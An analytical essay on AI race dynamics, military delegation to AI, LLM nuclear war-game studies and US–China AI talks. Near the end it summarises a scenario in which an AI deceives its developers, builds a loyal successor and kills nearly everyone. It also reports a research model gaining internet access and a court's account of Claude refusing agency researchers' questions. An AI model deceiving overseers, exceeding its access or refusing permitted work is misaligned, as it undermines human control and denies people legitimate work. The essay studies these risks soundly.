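At the lower risk, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 0.64 each, although both would prefer the 0.76 they would get if both slowed down. At the higher risk, a country that expects its rival to slow down should slow down too, because it would get only 0.55 by racing alone. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt when the risk from a lone racer passes 24 percent.

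Which game governments play depends on the risk they believe in, and one confident government is enough to start a race. If one government believes the lower figures and the other the higher ones, the first will race whatever the second does. The second will expect this and race too, even though it thinks a race is as likely as not to end in disaster.

Hostility toward a rival, like confidence, can make racing look better than slowing down. If a rival's win were worth 0 instead of 0.6, mutual slowing would be worth only 0.475, and racing alone would be better even at the higher risk. Officials who think defeat is as bad as extinction will therefore race at levels of risk that almost no one else would accept.

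In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue that a country deciding whether to race should multiply the extra chance of being first by how much better first place is than second, then compare the result with the shared harm from hurried development. If racing while its rival holds back raises a country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, and first place is worth 60 points more than second, racing gains it 18 points. If the shared harm is below 18 points, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is higher, they face a game in which both can hold back. The model assumes that one racer creates all the danger, so a country does not reduce the danger by slowing down once its rival has started. If a second racer adds much to the danger, this assumption makes racing look too attractive.

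*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares racing with a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. Neither side is about to win during a mutual pause, so fear of losing gives neither a reason to break it. The level of risk that would keep the pause stable then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 percent risk is enough, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. One reader replied that leaders who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more than these ratios assume, since they would otherwise die.

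In theory, a slowdown in which somebody still wins is harder to sustain than a complete stop. But a complete stop means giving up or postponing all the benefits of AI.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. AI powerful enough to defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, since slow improvement would give others time to catch up, and a sudden jump would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

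Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why a country's superintelligence project might not provoke a rival to attack, and argue that none of them supports racing. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case it is not racing and there is no hurry. It might not know about the project, but the large data centres would make secrecy difficult. Or it might think it could still win, but in that case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

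The argument works best against people who want to race to superintelligence for military dominance. Someone who expects AI to bring a useful but limited advantage can reject its starting assumption. That person has less reason to fear an attack or a sudden loss of control, but also less reason to accept great risks to be first. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead.

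Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will do the same. In the higher-risk example above, it would need to be more than 25 percent sure. Neither threshold requires perfect verification, but both are low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes, and the figure of 10 is an assumption.

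They also give an example in which racing is rational. An American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. The government also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will therefore go ahead. To change its mind, someone would have to persuade it that American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely.

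*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. It then lowers the value of mutual racing to 1 because racing increases several kinds of catastrophic risk. A country whose rival holds back still does better by racing, since 4 is more than 3. The paper next lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because a small lead might not bring dominance and a rival could steal or sabotage the leading model. With this second change, a country whose rival holds back does equally well whether it races or not.

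The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so valuing a lead slightly differently would restore the dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because racing gives the rival a reason to race.

### Whether safety work needs time or better models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain how speed reduces safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the models at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. A hurried company will also tend to assign more of its staff and computers to making models stronger. And tests for dangerous abilities achieve little if competition keeps the company from stopping when a model fails one.

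Supporters of speed can answer that researchers learn most from the newest models, which can also do some of the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too. This argument is more convincing for technical research than for safety as a whole, because laws, military agreements and emergency plans also reduce the danger, and better models do not make a legislature deliberate much faster.

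Models of AI competition start from different assumptions about whether racing leaves room for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period when AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. It assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a common rule chosen to benefit the laboratories as a group would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

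Each laboratory moves too fast because it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the added danger. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the risk only to about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little from the White House accord, which sets no speed limit.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates with time. In Gan's main calculation, safety learning continues at half its normal rate even when no computing power is devoted to it. If researchers could learn only from stronger models, 69 months would bring much less benefit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two equal competitors, likewise takes the speed of safety learning as given and the same for both. Such models can be used to estimate how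 much extra time would help if it improves safety, but not to test whether it does.

### When a large lead makes room for safety

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the argument for keeping a lead and using it to improve safety. When competitors know each other's capabilities, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, so close races are more dangerous, and a lead as large as the enmity between competitors allows complete safety. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022) also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous, and that investment in safety could even raise the risk by encouraging earlier use of immature systems.

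*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) implies that a leading country could choose to pause while its rival keeps racing. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. In its winner-takes-all case, two evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause only if they think a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speed, then by the paper's formulas it will pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The rival will keep racing until that figure reaches about 3.6.

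The leader's caution still helps in this case. The leader keeps a 62 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent. But a country that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to a halt. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence. If the loser later built an unsafe one of its own, the leader's caution would have made it safer only if it could use the extra time to help or stop its rival.

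A large lead makes room for safety only if the leader knows roughly how far ahead it is and is willing to use the time for safety work. The leader also has to keep its methods from leaking. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concluded from the history of the atomic bomb that even security like that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas out, so rivals would stay close behind. Ord therefore opposed leaving AI safety work until just before the decisive breakthrough. The lead also must not frighten the rival into attacking. A moderate lead in a technology with limited military effects meets these conditions more easily than a large lead in a race for dominance.

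### Races that last

Companies and governments can adjust their plans as they watch one another, so they can reward restraint. In a second model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose again in each round until one of them develops artificial general intelligence. A country might slow down because it expects the other to race from then on if it cheats. This threat works if artificial general intelligence is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better in the meantime when neither races. As it gets closer, less time remains to punish cheating. A promise to slow down is therefore weakest when AI is most dangerous, unless by then the countries fear catastrophe enough to hold back without the threat.

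*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that fear of catastrophe alone can restrain selfish companies. In its model of two companies, knowledge about safety advances at a steady speed. If the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race when this danger is low. When it is high, the leader may go somewhat past the safe level, but then stops and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The companies consider only their own lost profits, and would be more cautious if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

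Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that ignorance was safest. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to one another. Since real companies respond to each other's releases within months, Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, at least where companies have some hope of mutual restraint. Gan argues that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and the pressure to race would disappear. In practice, laboratories publish with delays and omissions, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

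Mathematical models do not show that a race is inevitable, and newer ones include more ways for cooperation to arise. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

Several AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic would delay the first and largest stage of training its next model by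 at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

A company in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma would have done none of this, so the pauses count against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a serious loss. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and followed a failure in its own laboratory. A company has selfish reasons to fix such a failure even if its rivals keep going, such as avoiding lawsuits and the theft of its secrets. The models above mostly leave out these risks to the company itself and include only the shared danger.

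Anthropic's delay is a better test because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company can go six weeks without a large training run and lose much less than six weeks of progress. The delay is also far shorter than the year or two Amodei thinks safety work needs.

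Competition can encourage caution. In the essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice. None of the models above includes this competition for staff. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, although Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised. Companies seem more likely to copy practices that attract employees than delays that lose customers.

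Gan's model suggests that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Anthropic's announcement could provide a small test of this, but by early December it was only days old, and it was too soon to know whether any competitor would slow down too or use the six weeks to get ahead.

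## Whether rivalry requires handing decisions to AI

Countries can race to use AI as well as to build it. If a rival lets machines make decisions faster than people can, an army that waits for a person to approve each action could lose before it responds. This is an argument for delegation, which means letting an AI system make a decision, or following its advice so routinely that the human check is a formality.

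### The argument at its strongest

An anti-ship missile flying low at twice the speed of sound may come over the horizon less than a minute before it hits. Jamming can cut the radio link to a drone, and then nobody can approve its attack. In such cases, a military that insists on human approval gives up much of a weapon's value, and a rival that doesn't will act first. A government also cannot easily check whether its rival has kept people in charge, since the difference may be a software setting. Each side therefore has reason to assume the other has removed human approval and to remove its own.

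American officials have worried for years that the government moves too slowly. In 2021 the NSCAI complained that the US government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed", as Responsible Statecraft recounts. The most forceful official text is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In this memorandum, dated 9 January, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "therefore speed wins". He wrote that commanders had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

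Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" of rapid progress, set up a board that could waive requirements not fixed by law, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One project would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memo names no rival, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets it as a plan for competing with China.

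Most of the memo concerns how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast AI makes decisions. It contains no order to remove people from decisions to use force. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But hurried adoption can still weaken human control, because officers have less time to learn when a new system fails. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption, not by performance. That is somewhat unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but he did not ask for a measure of how often the systems are wrong.

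### Advice, approval and autonomous action

An AI system can give advice, which a person weighs against other information. It can propose a specific action and wait for approval. Or it can act autonomously, perhaps with someone watching who can stop it. The delegation argument is mainly a case for autonomous action, but time pressure can leave little practical difference between that and action that requires approval.

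Suppose 20 officers work around the clock to check 1,000 proposed targets a day, which gives them about 29 minutes per target. If a faster system proposes 5,000 targets a day and the number of officers stays the same, they have less than six minutes for each. The rules still require a person to approve every strike, but that person has time to do little more than read the screen.

People also learn from experience to agree with the system. If it is right 98 percent of the time, an officer who approves everything will be too, and one who works hard enough to catch half the mistakes will be right 99 percent of the time. Superiors may not notice that difference, but they will notice that the second officer is slower. An officer who rejects a target usually has to explain why, while one who approves it can point to the system. A human check is therefore most useful when the person has time and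 separate information, and can say no without damaging their career.

### Missile defence

The argument for delegating decisions is most convincing for missile defence. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically find and shoot at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. The target is usually a machine, and the defender can tell that a missile is approaching without guessing at an enemy's intentions.

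Even in missile defense, delegating decisions to software has killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in that war the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, mistaking just one in 10,000 for a missile would threaten about four friendly aircraft.

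Commanders can let a system fire automatically during a large attack and require a person's approval when most of the objects in the sky are friendly, so the remedy was not necessarily to have a person approve every shot. The speed of a rival's missiles justifies automatic defence against them, but it doesn't justify automating decisions in general.

### Targeting in the Iran war

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence. One of the US strikes that day hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike reportedly killed about 120 children, and a UN-backed mission counted more than 150 deaths in all.

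The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images taken over almost a decade showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

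The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they said some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

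Maven's exact role is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. No public evidence shows that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

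If Cooper is right, the strike is better evidence of the limits of human approval than of the dangers of autonomous action. A person who approved the target from the same outdated record would have repeated the record's error, even with an extra hour to think. Looking at the satellite images again might have saved the school.

The strike is also a poor example of a rival forcing anyone to hurry. Iran did not have faster targeting software that the Americans had to match. The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, and the school had been there for years. The strongest military reason for haste was probably surprise, since mobile weapons and commanders can move once an attack begins, but that reason does not apply to buildings.

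An experiment by the testing company Vals suggests that current AI would not have been a dependable second check. Vals gave AI models public satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model, and in 72 percent when Vals described the images as coming from a video game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test was much simpler than military targeting, and Vals asked the models to find targets, not to look for reasons to spare a building. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often real planners would make the mistake, and no evidence of whether Claude contributed to the strike.

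Hitting many targets quickly did not win the war either. *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), from the Iranian agency ABNA, summarises a Newsweek analysis in which Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues that leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the target list was nearly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz remained almost closed to oil tankers.

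### Nuclear command and the Dead Hand

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put the system, officially called Perimeter, into service in 1985. Its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate. The journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how designers considered a fully automatic system, but the one they built kept people in it:

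1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch the system on.
2. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
3. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. Those officers could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

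Perimeter is therefore a precedent for automating much of the process, but not for automating the last step. It also served a different purpose from the one in the delegation argument. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders warned of a possible attack could wait to find out whether it was real, knowing that someone would retaliate even if they died.

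On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five approaching American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The incident shows the value of having someone ask whether a warning makes sense before acting on it, though one good guess doesn't show that people are usually better than machines at judging warnings.

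A government that can still retaliate after an attack has little need for a machine that launches in seconds. Submarines and mobile launchers give it time to decide, which makes them a better response to a fast rival than automation. Countries without such forces are in a harder position, and Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation may also help in bargaining. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats can be more believable when automated systems back them, because people have less control. But that loss of control would make a false alarm more dangerous.

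### Civilian government

Most civilian decisions are less urgent than decisions in battle. A tax office can take a week to decide a case, and citizens have a right to challenge the result. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, used a simple automated calculation to accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. The calculation often assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, which was wrong for anyone with irregular work. The government eventually conceded that the scheme was unlawful and repaid the money. The scheme had nothing to do with foreign competition, but officials who adopt AI to keep up with China could make the same kind of mistake faster.

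Cyber defence is the main exception. An attack can spread through a network in minutes, so software has to be able to disconnect a computer without waiting for human approval. If it disconnects one by mistake, someone can usually reconnect it easily. A government could reasonably delegate that decision while leaving people to decide whether to accuse a foreign country or strike back.

The competitive case for AI in government is more often about cost and growth than about the need to make decisions within seconds. A country whose officials approve power plants in two months could build faster than one whose officials take two years. But most of that delay comes from queues and paperwork, which AI advice could shorten while an official still made the decision.

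### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In his memo, Hegseth also told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose models were already in use on classified networks, refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026) that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. But he thought present AI was "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without people, and he offered to work with the department on making it more reliable.

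The department threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence contracts, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei objected that the first threat treated the company as a danger while the second treated Claude as essential. Hegseth announced the designation the day after the statement, one day before the war with Iran began, and formally issued it on 3 March.

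Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's two designations of Anthropic, which rest on different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and found it reasonable to fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The court did not require proof that Anthropic intended harm. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit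 Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Both sides worried about unreliable AI. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong people, and the department feared that it would refuse a lawful order. The department's fear is a fair reason not to let a supplier decide during an operation what soldiers may do. It is also a reason not to make soldiers so dependent on a model that they would die if it refused an order.

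Both sides of the argument also invoked rivalry with China. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competed with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Amodei also worries that autonomous weapons could let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, a danger that would remain even if the AI worked perfectly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes this as his worry about too few "fingers on the button".

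### Language models in crisis games

To test how AI behaves in simulated crises, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Most tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All the models tested are now far out of date.

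Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model led a fictional nuclear power. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and an "accident" sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

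At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice. When the game had a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from a show of nuclear force to just above the threshold for threatening a full nuclear strike, and it went from losing every game to winning three-quarters of them. An official who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

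However, the rules of Payne's game encouraged the models to escalate. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side that gained enough won outright. The game did not represent the people who would die. A model could therefore use nuclear weapons because it understood how to win, and human players might have done the same. The study had only 21 games and no human players for comparison, so the 95 percent figure cannot serve as an estimate of what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis.

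*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems because it used separate questions with no winner. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers, but chose to threaten or use them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

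The two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's models together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would still include nuclear use. The rules of the game, its deadlines and the differences between the models could account for the rest of the gap between the results.

Jensen and colleagues found that the models' advice often changes, which is their most useful finding for anyone who might rely on such advice. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. Language can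 also affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A model can be consistent and still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 percent. Jensen and colleagues did not compare the models with human experts, who might also disagree with one another. An earlier study compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

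Such games can reveal faults that should rule a system out, such as inconsistent answers. A commander who asks a model a question once has no way of knowing that it might give the opposite answer if asked again. The games cannot predict what a president would do with an AI adviser, because real advisers have more information and presidents can ask questions.

### When a faster decision is worse

The main reply to the delegation argument is that a fast decision is no advantage if it is wrong. The Defense Department used to make this point itself. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio.

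The strength of the reply depends on how many errors a human check prevents and how often it makes the machine act too late. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine acting immediately is right 80 percent of the time, while a machine with a human check is right 95 percent of the time when it acts soon enough. If acting wrongly and acting too late are equally bad, the check is worth keeping as long as it makes the machine too late in fewer than 16 percent of cases. If a wrong action is twice as bad, the limit rises to 33 percent. Delays in missile defence may well exceed such a limit, but they should fall far below it when the decision is whether to bomb a building that has stood in the same place for years.

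A rival's use of AI to make military decisions gives an army less reason to do the same than advocates of delegation suggest. An army has reason to use a reliable system whether or not its rival does. If the system often fires at the wrong things, a rival that relies on it is hurting itself, and an army that copied the rival would hurt itself too. The rival's choice matters most when a fast first strike can decide a war before either side suffers from its own system's errors. Dispersed forces, backup communications and other protection can make that less likely and give people more time to decide.

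### Institutions that defer because their competitors do

Over a longer period, people could lose control without any emergency. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does most of that work better and more cheaply, institutions that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Each replacement can make sense alone, but together they remove this reason for institutions to serve people.

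Suppose a ministry lets AI draft its budget because a rival country's ministry works faster that way. After ten years, few officials can judge a draft without AI, so they approve what they receive. Parliament could still legally reject the budget, but it would have no other budget to adopt. Competition would also make it hard to go back, because retraining officials would take years and the rival would keep working faster in the meantime.

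Critics can answer that people who own shares, vote and have capable AI assistants would notice what was happening and object. If the assistants really served them, people might even supervise governments better than they do today. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because everyone's separate choices can add up to a bad result even if each assistant serves its user faithfully. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, since no large institution has yet handed most of its decisions to AI. It also depends on competition being severe enough to punish caution, yet many governments survive for decades despite being much less efficient than their neighbours.

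*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a similar process that takes only a few months. Researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their most advanced AI system is deceiving them and may be pursuing its own goals. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using the system. In the "race" ending, they apply quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and they carry on because stopping might let China win. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

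This is a story, and it was written so that the system would be untrustworthy. If the system had been trustworthy, continuing would have looked wise. The useful part is the officials' reasoning. A Chinese lead would be a drawback of stopping, but it is not evidence about whether the American system is safe. Fear of China leads the officials to accept weaker evidence of safety just when they need stronger evidence. In the other ending, the committee restricts the system and researchers catch it lying.

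## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

People who want to win the AI race and people who put peace first could both accept a slowdown that China observed as strictly as the United States. They disagree about whether the two countries can negotiate one. If they can, a country that races is giving up a better option. If not, the United States could slow down only by gambling that China would too, which makes the case for staying ahead much stronger.

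### What an agreement would have to settle

Negotiators would first have to choose what to limit. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's options, which range from bans on certain dangerous uses, through tests for acute risks and an international standards body, to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a limit on the overall pace of development would be much harder to keep, because a country could gain so much by breaking it. He wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so narrow that cheating would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

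Checking compliance is harder than it was with missiles, because satellites can count most launchers but not copies of a model. A finished AI model with a trillion weights is a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone and takes only hours to copy. An inspector who found the drive would still have to run the model to learn what it could do. Researchers can also improve a model with better code, which leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Most proposals therefore limit the chips and data centres that AI needs.

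A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the honest country can still catch up after a breach. Suppose inspectors take three months to notice a secret project, and the honest country takes two more to restart its own work. If AI has made research five times faster by then, the cheating country has gained more than two years of ordinary progress. Monitoring that would be fast enough today could therefore be too slow later.

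### What Trump and Xi have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine, and neither offered the other a way to verify it.

China has made broader proposals. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Both emphasise human control and a larger role for developing countries, but neither would limit computing power or the pace of development. In the summer of 2026, Xi called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

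Trump and Xi held their planned summit in Washington on 24 September 2026. Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). The two leaders nevertheless set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump therefore seems to object more to global regulators than to any arrangement with China. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

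Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The link to trade gives the AI talks senior officials and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still unclear whether the incident channel was working.

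Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These rules differ, since a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included either rule. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

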